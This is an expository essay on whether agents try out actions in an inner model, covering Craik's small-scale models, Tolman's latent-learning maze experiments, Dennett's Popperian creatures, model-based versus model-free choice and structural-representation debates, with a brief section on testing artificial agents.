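# Trying out actions in an inner model: Craik's small-scale models, Tolman's cognitive maps and Dennett's Popperian creatures

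## What it means to try out an action internally

An agent tries out an action internally when it works out what the action would lead to, without performing it, and uses this to decide whether to perform it. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether any animal besides humans does this, and the same question now comes up about artificial agents.

The usual setting for the dispute is a rat in a maze. Suppose a hungry rat has run the same straight path to a food box every day for weeks. Two side paths also leave the junction where the rat starts. The shorter one rejoins the straight path halfway along, and the longer one rejoins it just before the food box. The rat has explored both. One morning it runs up the straight path, meets a barrier three-quarters of the way along, and comes back to the junction.

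The rat could now choose by trained response. Weeks of running and eating have trained it to run straight on at the junction and, more weakly, to turn into the shorter side path. When the stronger response fails, the rat falls back on the weaker one and takes the shorter path. The weaker response carries no information about where that path goes.

The rat could choose by stored values, which are something like a score for each path based on how soon food followed when it went that way. The scores might be 0.9 for the straight path, 0.7 for the shorter side path and 0.4 for the longer one. The barrier has lowered the straight path's score but not the other two, so the rat again takes the shorter side path, which brings it out in front of the barrier.

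Or the rat could work out where each path leads, and only this is inner trial. The shorter side path comes out on the near side of the barrier and the longer one on the far side, so the rat takes the longer one, which until that morning had the lowest score of the three paths. One rat taking the longer path is weak evidence of inner trial, since a rat that picked a side path at random would take it half the time.

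### The four parts of inner trial

Inner trial has four parts, and an agent can have some of them without the others:

1. A model of the surroundings, meaning stored information about what is where and what follows from what. The rat's model includes the fact that the shorter path comes out below the barrier.
2. Candidate actions, which the agent represents as options before it takes any of them.
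3. A prediction for each candidate, drawn from the model, of what would come of it.
4. A choice that depends on the predictions. Had they come out differently, the agent would have acted differently.

Trying out an action internally requires the choice of action to depend on the predictions. A driver whose navigation device has computed times for three routes may still take the usual road without looking at the screen. The car then contains a model, candidate routes and predictions, but they don't affect where it goes. Similarly, a rat could have the whole maze in memory and still turn left out of habit.

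In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) distinguishes having a map from testing actions internally, and finds much better evidence for maps. Honeybees find their way home after several disruptions that would make simpler methods fail, such as steering by one landmark near the hive. Octopuses return to their dens from long, looping foraging trips, often from a different direction than they left in, which may also point to a map. Godfrey-Smith thinks it is unclear whether any animals other than humans test actions internally, though some mammals and birds may.

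An animal can also have a good model of events without including its own actions in it. In Godfrey-Smith's example, an animal sees wind shake a branch and fruit fall. It may learn to expect fruit whenever the wind blows, and even how much wind brings down which fruit, without ever thinking to shake the branch itself. A team led by the psychologist Alex Taylor built a puzzle box with the same structure. Two-year-old children learned from watching it that they could produce the effect themselves. New Caledonian crows did not, although they readily repeated actions that had earned them food. The contrast illustrates the difference between predicting an event and considering an action, though failure on one box does not show that crows never reason this way.

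### Learning from reward alone

In stimulus-response learning, a situation comes to trigger a movement, with no stored information about what the movement leads to. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike gave the classic rule for this learning, the law of effect, in *Animal Intelligence* (1911). Under this law, when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and so more likely to recur, while those followed by discomfort become less likely to recur. To avoid guessing at feelings, Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs by behaviour, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve. Reinforcement is the usual word for an outcome, such as food, that makes the behaviour before it more likely to recur.

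The outcome has to come soon after the action. Thorndike imagined four boxes from which a cat could escape by turning a button, with the door opening one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds later. He wrote that the cat would learn fastest in the first box and almost certainly never in the last. On this account, food and freedom strengthen the connection between the box and turning the button, but they are not part of that connection. The cat need not know that turning the button opens the door.

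Thorndike rejected the rival explanation, held by many writers of his time, that the idea of an act, or of its result, tends by itself to produce the act. He argued that the law of effect, together with a law of exercise (repetition also strengthens a connection), accounts for all learning. He accepted that ideas occur. For example, a man in church sees others uncover their heads, thinks of taking off his own hat, and takes it off. Thorndike saw the thought as a link in a chain of habits, in which the sight had come to trigger the thought and the thought had come to trigger the movement.

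If an experimenter finds a representation of an act or its outcome in an agent just before the agent moves, the representation may be no more than a trained cue. It counts towards trying out an action internally only if what it predicts affects the agent's choice.

### Stored values and worked-out consequences

Reinforcement learning, the computational theory of how an agent can learn from reward which actions to take, makes precise the difference between the rat that goes by scores and the rat that works out where the paths lead. The first rat's choice is model-free, meaning that it relies on stored values of actions, while the second rat's choice is model-based, meaning that the rat uses a model to work out the consequences of the actions at the time of choice.

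*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) illustrates this with a common laboratory task. A hungry rat presses a lever, which drops a food pellet into a tray, and then goes to the tray and eats. A model-free learner stores one number for each action in each situation, which Daw and his co-authors call a cached value. At the start, pressing has the value 1 and going to the tray has the value 0. Once the pellet has dropped, these values are reversed. The learner favours the action with the higher number, but the number does not record that it stands for a pellet.

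A model-based learner instead stores the steps themselves: pressing leads to a pellet in the tray, going to the tray then leads to eating, and going to the tray too early leads to nothing. To choose, it chains these steps, checks what the end of each chain is worth, and arrives at the same preference for pressing.

A cached value predicts how much reward to expect but not what will happen, and it is produced without a model. This difference affects behaviour only once the pellets change in value, for example because the rat has eaten its fill. The model-based learner then runs through the same chain, finds that the outcome is now worth 0, and stops pressing the lever. The model-free learner still has a value of 1 stored for pressing, so it continues until new experience lowers that value.

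Experimenters have given real rats this test. They train the rats to press a lever for food, then lower the food's value by letting the rats eat it beforehand or by pairing it with illness. They then offer the lever again without delivering food, so that the rats cannot learn anything new about the lever during the test. As Daw and colleagues summarise the results, rats with moderate training press much less once the food has lost its value. After long training with one lever and one food, the loss of value no longer makes a difference, but rats trained on two actions for two different foods stay sensitive to it even after long training. Rats with lesions in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, also stay sensitive despite long training, while rats with lesions in the prelimbic cortex, towards the front, are insensitive even after moderate training.

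So the same lever press can come from a stored value or from working out its consequences, and in a single animal control can pass from one to the other with practice. Daw and his colleagues explain why a brain would keep both methods. Searching through consequences takes time and memory, and errors build up with every step, but it can use new information immediately. Stored values take little computation to use but are slow to correct. The researchers propose that the brain relies on whichever system gives the less uncertain estimate in each case.

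If a rat stops pressing a lever after the pellets it delivers lose their value, that is good evidence that a prediction about the outcome governs the rat's choice. It is weaker evidence that the rat compared alternatives before it moved. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of this line of research, call an action goal-directed if the behaviour reflects knowledge of what the action leads to and the agent wants that outcome at the moment of choice. Neither condition requires the agent to consider several possible actions. A rat with one lever would need only a stored link from the lever to the pellet and another from the pellet to its present value.

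### Craik, Tolman and Dennett

Three authors who gave the idea of inner trial much of its present form were each answering a different question.

Kenneth Craik, a psychologist at Cambridge, asked how thought can predict events, such as how an engineer can know that a bridge will bear a train before anyone has built it. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he proposed that the brain carries a small-scale model of the outside world and of the organism's own possible actions, and runs this model in place of the real thing. Edward Tolman, who studied rats in mazes at Berkeley, asked what a rat has learned once it can get through a maze without mistakes. In 1948 he answered that it has learned a cognitive map, meaning information about routes, places and their relations, rather than a chain of trained responses. Dolan and Dayan trace the later experiments with devalued food back to the dispute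 over which of these a rat learns.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how to explain intelligence without assuming it from the start. *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away* (Dennett, 1975) opens with the poet Paul Valéry's remark that it takes two to invent anything, one to make up combinations and one to choose among them. Dennett argued that any creature that learns must have something like natural selection inside it, with a process that generates variants and a test that removes the bad ones. In the 1990s he ranked creatures by where that test takes place. Skinnerian creatures learn by performing actions, and above them are Popperian creatures, which first reject some bad actions internally.

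Craik's hypothesis covers all four parts of inner trial, but he argued for it mostly by analogy with calculating machines and admitted that there was little evidence from the nervous system. Tolman had experimental evidence, mainly about the map. Dennett cared most about selection. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) accepts that the inner test needs a great deal of information about the outer world, but calls what holds that information only "an inner something-or-other".

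Dennett also left room for borderline cases. In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), he describes his creatures as deliberate caricatures and suggests that the simplest Popperian ones rank their options by an immediate good or bad feeling. A rat that once got sick after eating a certain food, and now refuses it at the first sniff, is close to this. Godfrey-Smith is stricter. He requires something inside the animal to assess the consequences of the action, so a filter that only holds some actions back does not qualify. By the four parts listed above, his condition rightly excludes the rat, which rejects an option without predicting anything from a model. Such a filter could still be a step toward trying out actions internally.

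Any criteria for testing today's AI agents that are named after Craik, Tolman or Dennett are reconstructions, because all three wrote their accounts for other purposes.

### Why the question arises for artificial agents

An agent can choose actions by using stored values or by computing consequences, and on a task that stays the same, both methods may lead to identical choices. When a programmer has written the choosing procedure by hand, anyone can read the code and see which method it uses. The designers of a large neural network specify only the training, through which the network acquires its procedure. The network may come to contain a world model (in AI, a predictor of how an environment changes, usually in response to actions) and use it to choose. It may also contain a world model without using it, or just have learned good responses to a very large number of situations. Success at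 the task doesn't show which of these is the case.

The difference between trying out an action internally and performing it matters most when mistakes are dangerous. Dennett remarks that learning by performing actions works well as long as an early error does not kill the learner. An agent that can reject an action internally has a chance to avoid such an error, if its model correctly predicts the action's result.

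Dennett uses nest building to show how alike two quite different procedures can look. A child could watch a weaverbird and copy its nest, with the same pieces of grass in the same order, and a film of the two at work would seem to show the same process twice. But the bird, as far as anyone can tell, runs a set of narrow routines that evolution supplied. To tell such cases apart without opening the brain, Dennett recommends putting abnormal obstacles and opportunities in the builder's way. His favourite example is an experiment by Lars Wilsson, in which beavers plastered mud on loudspeakers that were playing recordings of running water.

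A blocked path is an obstacle of this sort, and food that has lost its value works similarly. An experimenter usually knows a laboratory rat's history well enough to say that the obstacle is new to it. An artificial agent may have met thousands of blocked paths in training, so even a correct detour on the first attempt could be a trained response to barriers.

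## Craik's small-scale model, 1943

Kenneth Craik studied philosophy and psychology at Edinburgh and took a doctorate at Cambridge for research on visual adaptation. According to the Science Museum Group's short biography, *Craik, Kenneth James William*, health problems kept him out of the armed forces, and he spent the war studying how people cope with military control panels and cockpits. Williams (2018), in *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, adds that he helped to design gun predictors, machines that calculate where an aircraft will be when a shell reaches it. Craik died in a cycling accident in May 1945, aged 31. Most of his research was published after his death, but he had already published *The Nature of Explanation*, a short book that compares the brain to such machines.

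### From a bridge to symbols and back

Craik sets out his hypothesis in the fifth chapter. He starts from a person who predicts something correctly, and divides what the person does into three steps:

1. Translation: the person turns an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols.
2. Reasoning: from these symbols the person derives further symbols.
3. Retranslation: the person turns the new symbols back into events, for example by building to a design, or at least recognises that an event matches the prediction.

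An engineer might write down that a train weighs 300 tonnes, calculate from the size of a bridge's girders that they will hold 900, and then have the bridge built. His calculation gives much the same answer as building the bridge first and driving a train across it, even though he had no actual bridge in his head.

Machines go through the same steps. Someone sets the gears of a calculating machine to positions that represent the outside process, and the mechanism moves them to new positions that represent the outcome. Craik proposes that a nervous system works this way too. The sense organs turn outside events into patterns of neural activity, these patterns excite others, and the last patterns in the series drive the muscles.

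The second step is the hardest to explain, because it has to reach correct conclusions without a little reasoner inside the head. Craik proposes that causes in the world correspond to causes in the brain. If a heavy load makes a girder bend, the neural pattern for the load triggers the pattern for the bend. Patterns that contradict one another, such as those for A = B, B = C and A ≠ C, physically cannot all stay active together. Each pattern should also stand for only one type of thing, since a pattern that stood for two could mislead. Craik does not commit himself on how synapses might do any of this.

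### Relation-structure

Craik defines a model as any physical or chemical system with a similar relation-structure to that of the process it imitates. He uses "relation-structure" to mean only that the model works in the same way as the process in the respects under consideration at the time. The model does not have to look like the process. For example, the tide predictor that the physicist Lord Kelvin designed in the late nineteenth century works out the tide with a set of pulleys on levers.

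Craik thinks such likenesses exist because all physical things consist of a few kinds of particle, so the same patterns keep recurring. He compares, for example, the emptying of a pool to the discharge of a cat's electrified fur. He also thinks brains are unusually well suited to making models. A person who tried to find out how far the whole numbers go by piling up bricks would run out of bricks, or the pile would fall over. A brain only has to produce a new combination of active cells, which does not have to balance as a pile of bricks does.

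Craik accepts that if two processes work alike, either could in principle serve as a model of the other. He says the only logical distinction between them is one of cheapness, speed and convenience. The designers of the liner *Queen Mary* tested a model in a tank, but nobody designs toy boats by testing the plans on Atlantic liners. For the same reason, he regards nervous systems as modelling the world, because they let people try out alternative bridges at less cost than building each one and sending a train over it.

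A model must differ from its object in some properties, so Craik expects every model to break down somewhere. A toy ship in a tank may show how a hull moves through water but not how it will rust. He also expects his own hypothesis, a mechanical account of thought, to break down somewhere, and wants to follow it far enough to find out where.

### The tide predictor in numbers

Kelvin's machine adds up oscillations. The real machine combined many, but two are enough to show the principle. The moon's pull raises a tide that peaks every 12.42 hours, and the sun's pull raises a smaller one that peaks every 12.00 hours. With invented amplitudes of 2 metres for the moon and 1 metre for the sun, the height of the water above its average level after *t* hours is

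h(t) = 2 cos(2πt / 12.42) + 1 cos(2πt / 12.00)

At the start, both oscillations are at their peak and the water stands 3 metres above average, which is a spring tide. The sun's oscillation finishes each cycle 0.42 hours sooner than the moon's, so the peaks drift apart. After 173.9 hours, or 7.2 days, the moon's oscillation has completed 14 cycles and is at its peak again, adding 2 metres. The sun's has completed 14.49 cycles and is almost at its lowest point, subtracting 1 metre. High water is now only 1 metre above average, which is a neap tide.

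The peaks coincide again when the sun's oscillation has gained one full cycle on the moon's:

T = 1 / (1/12.00 − 1/12.42) = (12.00 × 12.42) / 0.42 ≈ 354.9 hours ≈ 14.8 days

In that time the sun's oscillation goes through 29.57 cycles and the moon's through 28.57. The 14.8-day rhythm appears only when the two are combined.

In the machine, each pulley moves up and down in time with one oscillation, and a wire running over all the pulleys adds up their movements. The operator translates by setting the pulleys for a particular port, derives by turning the handle, and retranslates by reading the wire's movement as a water level. The machine can work through months of tides in far less time than they take to occur. As Craik would expect, it fails when a gale drives water into the harbour, because no pulley represents the gale.

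However, the tide predictor doesn't try anything out, because it has no actions of its own to represent and no options to compare. Suppose a ship needs the water to be 2 metres above its average level to clear a sandbar. The captain can look up high water, see that it will be 3 metres above average today and 1 metre a week from now, and decide to leave today. The captain supplies both the options and the choice. A gun predictor is closer to inner trial because its answer guides an action, but it works out where to point the gun and doesn't compare possible shots.

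### "Its own possible actions"

Psychologists remember Craik for a sentence near the end of the chapter, where he writes that an organism with a small-scale model of the outside world "and of its own possible actions" can try out alternatives and conclude which is best. Such an organism can also react to future situations before they arise, and use what it knows of the past to deal with the present and future.

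Unlike the tide predictor, the small-scale model also includes the organism's own possible actions, so the organism can use it to predict what would happen if it did one thing or another. In the chapter, Craik does not explain how a brain would represent these actions, where the alternatives would come from, or how the organism would judge which is best.

Only the part of the sentence about trying out alternatives and picking the best clearly describes inner trial. An animal can react to a future situation without comparing alternatives. A dog that salivates at the sound of a bell is reacting to food that has not yet arrived.

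Craik's account of animals has the same problem. He credits them with thought "on a more restricted scale", and his example is an animal that represents a danger before it comes and so avoids repeating the same bitter experience. But an animal that has been through the experience once may simply have acquired a trained response. The example would be stronger if the animal used what it knew about how a danger arises to avoid one it had never met. Craik finds hardly any examples of this ability in lifeless nature. His closest is the first trickle of water from a mountain spring, which smooths a channel for the larger stream that follows.

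### Peirce, Johnson-Laird and Williams

The idea of experimenting on something in the head is older than Craik. *What are mental models?*, a web introduction to the psychology of reasoning, traces it to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In 1896 Peirce described a reasoner who forms a diagram of the premises, notices relations in it that were not stated in them, and experiments on the diagram mentally to check that these relations would always hold. The 14.8-day cycle is such a relation, since it follows from the two oscillations but is not stated in either. Craik's organism, unlike Peirce's reasoner, has to decide what to do as well as work out what is true.

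The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird turned the idea into a theory of everyday reasoning in *Mental Models* (1983). On his theory, people who hear that a ball is on a table build a model with the ball above the table, and can see from the model that the table is under the ball. Deriving this from the formula "onTop(ball, table)" would take a further rule. A conclusion is valid if it holds in every model of the premises, and people make more mistakes when they have to consider more models. These models represent ways the world might be, which need not include actions the reasoner could take.

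Psychologists disagree about how much of this was already in Craik's work. According to *What are mental models?*, he thought that human reasoning rested on verbal rules. In his fifth chapter, though, Craik raises the possibility that all thought is modelling, and looks for familiar mechanisms that parallel even inference and the joining of words into sentences. Podnieks (2018), in *Philosophy of Modeling*, likewise reads Craik as covering scientific and mathematical models of every size, not just the small models of everyday reasoning.

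Williams reads Craik as holding that mental representations are models with a structure similar to that of their objects, that their main function is prediction, and that the brain's basic task is regulation. Williams argues that the ability to predict is not enough to show that an animal has a model. When a dog has learned that a bell comes before food, a model of bells and meals would, in his view, explain nothing that the learned association does not. An animal needs a model only if it can predict the results of many possible interventions, including some that nobody has carried out. Williams calls this ability counterfactual competence, and it is close to what trying out actions in an inner model requires.

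Papers published after Craik's death give good support for this reading. In one passage that Williams quotes, Craik distinguishes two kinds of purposive activity. In the first, an organism continues with whatever has succeeded so far, perhaps with no clear idea of a goal. In the second, it works towards a goal it clearly envisages, which Craik thinks must involve models of real activities and situations. The distinction resembles the later one between model-free and model-based choice.

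Williams now thinks that counterfactual competence is only part of what Craik had in mind. Craik also wanted prediction to make up for delays in the nervous system, so that the brain can keep up with fast events. A person catching a ball needs this kind of prediction but doesn't need to compare several ways of catching it.

Regulation is even less like trying out actions in an inner model. Craik's later papers describe the brain as part of a control system that keeps the body stable, through actions ranging from automatic control of body temperature to opening a window in a hot room. A simple regulator only has to detect and correct a departure from the right temperature. Williams admits that the link between regulating and modelling needs further argument. Regulation may explain why an organism would benefit from a model, but it doesn't show that the brain tries out actions.

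### Is similarity of structure too easy to find?

A well-known objection to Craik's definition is that, with enough objects, one can always define relations among them that have whatever structure one likes. The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem against Bertrand Russell in 1928. For example, one can match each of five spoons in a drawer to a different house in a street of five, and call two spoons "neighbours" if their houses stand side by side. The spoons then have the same structure as the street. If similar structure were enough, the spoons would be a model of the street, and every brain would contain a model of every street.

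The philosopher Nelson Goodman added that resemblance can't be what makes one thing represent another, because everything resembles everything else in some respect. Resemblance also runs both ways. The tide resembles Kelvin's machine as much as the machine resembles the tide, but the tide doesn't represent the machine.

Craik partly answers this by requiring a model to work like its object. The spoons do not work like anything, because their being "neighbours" has no effect on what happens in the drawer. But his requirement rules out only invented relations. A draining pool and a discharging cat really do work alike, yet neither is a model of the other until someone uses it as one. Craik's remark about cheapness and convenience suggests that use decides which of two similar things is the model.

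Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 (quoted by Podnieks) that one object is a model of another, for a given observer, to the extent that the observer can use the first to answer questions about the second. This definition works well for tide predictors, which have operators, but a brain has no operator inside it. A defender of Craik therefore has to explain what it would mean for a brain to use the similarity between a model and the thing it models.

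In *Structural representations* (2017), Gładziejewski and Miłkowski propose that a system exploits a similarity if its success depends causally on how good the similarity is. They apply this test to place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that become active when the rat is in a particular place and that together seem to form a map of its surroundings. Suppose an experimenter distorts these cells' activity while the rat is in a maze it knows. If the rat relies on the match between map and maze, it should get worse at finding the food as the distortion increases. If the experimenter then rebuilt the maze to fit the distorted map, the rat would move differently but find the food as well as before, since its success would depend on the match and not on the map alone.

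A thermostat fails this test, even though it contains a structural similarity. Its metal strip bends with the temperature, so the order of its shapes matches the order of the temperatures. If the strip's shape at 33 degrees were closer to its shape at 17 than to its shape at 34, the match would be lost, but the thermostat would work just as well as long as the odd shape still switched the furnace correctly. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski conclude that the strip is a detector and not a model.

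Their reply deals with the spoons and the thermostat, but it still admits very simple things. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, describes bees that learn to associate a colour with nectar. If a child paints all the flowers in a garden pink, nearby bees will learn to look for pink, and will do badly when the paint is gone. Bees near a field of sunflowers learn to look for yellow and continue to do well. The learned link helps a bee only if it corresponds to a lasting connection between colour and food, so it passes the test even though it is just an association.

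Artiga also examines a stricter condition from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, that the relations between internal states must themselves affect later processing or behaviour. The bee's association probably fails it, since nothing else in the bee needs to respond to the strength of the link. But according to one hypothesis about vision, the brain marks yellowness and roundness as belonging to the same object by making the neurons for each property fire in synchrony, and other neurons respond to this timing. That would satisfy Shea's condition without any trying out of actions.

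I think the reply from use succeeds against Newman and Goodman, because it gives a principled reason to ignore almost all the similarities one could find in a brain. But it does not show that the remaining similarities involve inner trial. A bee can use a similarity without comparing two actions, so the rest of the criterion has to come from what Craik says about trying out alternatives.

### Craik's criterion

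The criterion one can reconstruct from Craik's text keeps the four parts of inner trial but sets a stricter requirement for the model. The agent needs an internal process, not just stored information about its surroundings. This process must work like the environment in the respects that matter for the task and include the agent's own possible actions. The agent must run it on more than one alternative, and the results must determine which action it performs.

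Kelvin's machine works like the tide but meets none of the other conditions. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski come close to the full criterion when they describe how a system could use a model while the events it stands for are absent. The system transforms the model by its own activity, uses the result, for example to choose a course of action, and succeeds only if the transformation resembles what would really have happened.

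An imperfect model can meet the criterion. More detail takes more time and memory, and Gładziejewski and Miłkowski point out that a model that fits past experience too closely can predict worse. An agent with a poor model may reject a good action or choose a disastrous one, but it has still tried the action out. So failure at a task is not strong evidence against inner trial, and a mistake can even be evidence for it if a known gap in the model would produce that mistake.

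An agent's success at a task does not show how it chose its actions, so applying the criterion requires evidence from inside the system. An investigator would have to find the process, show that it runs through the alternatives before the agent acts, and then interfere with it. If the investigator made the process wrongly predict that the shorter of two bridges would collapse, an agent that relied on it should take the longer one.

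Craik had little evidence from the nervous system. He could point only to nerve impulses that parallel the stimuli that cause them, but a thermostat's strip parallels the temperature in the same way. He based his analogy with machines on the claim that modelling is the only method of prediction familiar from the physical sciences. That makes the hypothesis worth testing, but it does not show that any brain predicts by modelling.

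## Rats that learned mazes without reward: latent learning

Craik had to argue from machines, but Edward Tolman could point to experiments on rats. The ones he valued most concerned latent learning, learning that happens without an evident reward and shows in behaviour only when there is a reason to use it. In an autobiographical sketch reprinted in Ritchie's *Edward Chace Tolman* (1964), Tolman calls the latent-learning studies that H. C. Blodgett began the original crucial experiments for his view that learning is essentially cognitive.

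### A sudden fall in errors

In an experiment published in 1929, Blodgett ran hungry rats through a six-unit maze once a day and counted every entry into a blind alley as an error. One group found food in the box at the end from the first day. A second group first found food there on the seventh day, and a third group on the third day. Until then, these two groups ate only in their home cages, about two hours after each run.

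In *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento*, a critical review of such studies, Croake (1973) reports that the rats in the second group entered as many blind alleys on the seventh day as on the first. Once they had found food, their errors fell almost immediately to the level of the rats that had found it from the start. The third group's errors also dropped sharply after their first meal in the maze.

Tolman and C. H. Honzik published a larger version in 1930, with more rats and a maze of 14 units. Tolman later admitted that Honzik had done the work. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and the critical group found it only from day 11 on. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, shows the critical group improving dramatically on day 12. The one-day delay makes sense, because a rat running on day 11 couldn't know about the food until it reached the end. From day 12 on, these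 rats seemed to make slightly fewer errors than the rats that had always found food.

These results are hard to explain by the law of effect, Thorndike's rule that reward strengthens the response before it. Under that rule, food strengthens the connection between each point in the maze and the turn the rat made there. The rat should therefore learn nothing about the route from ten runs without food, and its continuing errors seem to confirm this. On day 11 it makes its usual errors and then eats. After that one rewarded run, it should do about as well on day 12 as an always-fed rat did on its second day.

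Suppose, using invented numbers, that rats fed in the maze every day make 10 errors on their first run and half an error fewer after each meal. By day 12 they have had 11 meals there and make 4.5 errors. By the same rule, a rat first fed there on day 11 should make 9.5 errors on day 12. In the experiments, such rats did about as well as the always-fed ones.

Even if one meal has an unusually strong effect on a rat that has waited so long for it, that meal should have strengthened wrong turns too, because it came after a run full of them. The food may have favoured correct turns slightly, since the last turn in each unit is always correct and the rat can't go on without it. But the same was true of the always-fed rats' first meal, and their errors didn't drop sharply the next day.

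The late-fed rats must therefore have learned something on the unfed runs that they did not use until they found food. Tolman accepted that hunger and food affect what a rat does. But in the sketch that Ritchie reprints, he objects to the idea that the rat learns because an irrelevant pleasantness hits it "as from a squirt gun" after it reaches the goal. He thought the rat learns what each turn leads to, and food at the end gives it a reason to use what it has learned.

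### Was there a hidden reward?

A defender of the law of effect can answer that food is not the only reward in a maze. The rat may like being lifted out and taken home at the end of each run, and it may also find it rewarding to get out of a blind alley or simply to explore. Tolman and Honzik's experiment gives this some support, since even the rats that never found food improved a little over the 17 days.

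Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl (1951) built a copy of Blodgett's maze and let rats explore it for two days with no food or water inside. According to Croake, the rats came to avoid the blind alleys. MacCorquodale and Meehl concluded that escape from a blind alley had reinforced the correct turns.

Weak rewards like these would explain a slow improvement, but not a sudden one. For that, the defender needs a further idea, which Clark Hull supplied. Hull was a stimulus-response theorist who, according to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, hoped to calculate the exact probability of each response from quantities such as habit strength, drive and incentive. Croake writes that the latent-learning results led Hull to add the incentive term. In simplified form, his revised theory is

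tendency to respond = habit strength × drive × incentive

Suppose weak rewards have given the correct turn at a junction a habit strength of 0.6 and the wrong turn 0.4, and the rat's hunger sets drive at 1. With no food in the maze, incentive is only 0.1. The two tendencies are then 0.06 and 0.04, so close that small random fluctuations often send the rat the wrong way. After the rat has found food, incentive rises to 1 and the tendencies become 0.60 and 0.40. If the fluctuations stay the same size, the rat now usually makes the correct turn, although neither habit has changed.

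This is a good answer to Blodgett, but it gives up the original claim that food in the end box has to stamp in the correct turns. Instead, the food makes the rat act on habits that weaker rewards had already formed. Hull and Tolman could then agree that the rats had learned before they found the food, but disagree about whether the rats had learned habits or had learned what each turn led to.

C. E. Buxton (1940) tried to remove the hidden reward from the experiment. He let rats explore a 12-unit maze for three nights, putting them in and taking them out at various points so that no one place became the way home. He then made them hungry, put each rat directly into the food box for a few bites, and moved it to the start. Croake reports that the rats that had explored could find their way back to the food. The reward of being taken home can't explain this, since it had not favoured any one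 route. The reward of escaping from blind alleys could still explain it, at least in part, because a rat that avoids blind alleys will reach the food box sooner wherever it starts.

### Food to the left, water to the right

Tolman thought the best demonstration of latent learning was probably one by Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt at the University of Iowa, although Spence was not an ally of his. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* calls Spence perhaps the most prominent stimulus-response theorist of animal learning.

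Spence and Lippitt used a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. Before each day's runs, the rats ate and drank as much as they wanted, so neither food nor water was a reward at the time. They still ran, because after each run the experimenters moved them from the end box to a cage with other rats. Each rat made four runs a day, two to each side, for seven days. The experimenters then made some of the rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the next run, more of the hungry rats went left than right, and more of the thirsty rats went right than left. Both differences were statistically reliable.

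This result is harder to explain with Hull's formula than Blodgett's was. Both arms had led equally often to the same reward, the cage with other rats. If the two turns have equal habit strengths as a result, say 0.5 each, multiplying both by the same drive and incentive leaves them equal. According to the formula, then, hunger should make the rat run faster but should not make it more likely to turn left.

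A defender could propose that each arm has its own incentive, and that thirst raises only the incentive of the right arm. But thirst can do that only if the rat has stored the fact that the right arm leads to water, so the defender would be accepting most of what Tolman claimed about this maze.

Croake reports that Spence and Lippitt switched the rats' need the next day, and the rats failed to change sides. Perhaps the reward they had just found on one side outweighed what they knew about the other, or perhaps they had too few cues to tell the arms apart. Meehl and MacCorquodale (1948) used a T-shaped maze in which a rat had to turn a second time in the same direction at the end of the arm. Their rats made 40 runs while sated, and a significant number then went to the appropriate side when their need changed. Croake suggests that the second turn helped by giving the rats more cues.

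### A mixed record

By 1951 there were enough experiments for Donald Thistlethwaite to sort them into four groups, which Croake also uses:

1. Rats run a maze with little or no reward, and then food appears at the end, as in Blodgett's experiment.
2. Rats explore or live in an empty maze for a while before a reward appears in it.
3. Sated rats run a maze that contains food or water, and then become hungry or thirsty.
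4. Hungry or thirsty rats run a maze that contains things they need or things they do not. The experimenters then satisfy the earlier need and test the rats again.

In the first group, Croake lists six positive studies and two failures, by Reynolds and by Meehl and MacCorquodale. In the second, he lists nine positive studies and two failures. The third group also has failures. H. H. Kendler's sated rats learned nothing measurable about where the food and water were. In an experiment by Irving Maltzman, rats found a companion behind each end box and later chose no better than chance when hungry or thirsty.

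Croake has an explanation for most of the failures. Blodgett had used wet mash, which suits a rat that is both hungry and thirsty, while Reynolds and others used dry food. Kendler tested only 12 rats. Maltzman's rats may have cared more about the companion than about the food. Denny and Davis used end boxes that Croake considers too alike for a rat to tell apart.

These explanations are plausible, but Croake offers them after the fact, and most of them defend latent learning against the failed experiments. He examines the successes less critically. For example, he counts a study by Karn and Porter as positive even though he reports that its differences were not statistically significant. His conclusion that latent learning is real still seems right, since the positive results come from several designs and many experimenters. The failures suggest that rats show it only when they have noticed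 the food and can tell the places apart.

Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, Latent Learning, and Cognitive Maps*, found several recurring errors in 48 introductory psychology textbooks from 1948 to 2004. The textbooks often claim that latent learning experiments prove beyond doubt that learning needs no reinforcement, that behavioural theories could not explain the results, and that a cognitive map is therefore the only explanation. They also describe B. F. Skinner, mistakenly in Jensen's view, as a stimulus-response theorist who thought reinforcement was necessary for learning.

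The caption to the Macmillan figure comes close to the first of these errors. It describes the late-fed rats as having learned a lot although they "had never received reinforcements". This assumes that neither being lifted out of the maze nor getting out of a blind alley is a reinforcement.

### Making the food unattractive

Experimenters can also avoid the dispute over hidden rewards by rewarding rats openly and then changing the reward's value. In 1949, Tolman and Henry Gleitman had rats run a T-shaped maze with food in both end boxes, blocking one side at times so that every rat visited each box nine times. They then moved the boxes to another room, where each rat ate in one box and got an electric shock in the other. Croake reports that when the boxes were back in the maze two hours later, 22 of the 25 rats turned away from the side with the shock box. If each rat had chosen at random,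 at least 22 would have turned away from that side in about one in 13,000 experiments.

To choose the safe turn, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: which turn led to which box, and in which box it had later been shocked. Punishment could not have weakened either turn, because no rat had been shocked after turning left or right. Both turns had also led to food equally often.

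The lever test with devalued food, now known as outcome devaluation, is cleaner. In the version that the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981, hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one type of food pellet and got a second type whether they pressed or not. The experimenters then taught some rats to dislike the earned pellets, and others the free ones, by making them ill after they ate them. In a final test without food, the rats that disliked the earned pellets pressed less than the others.

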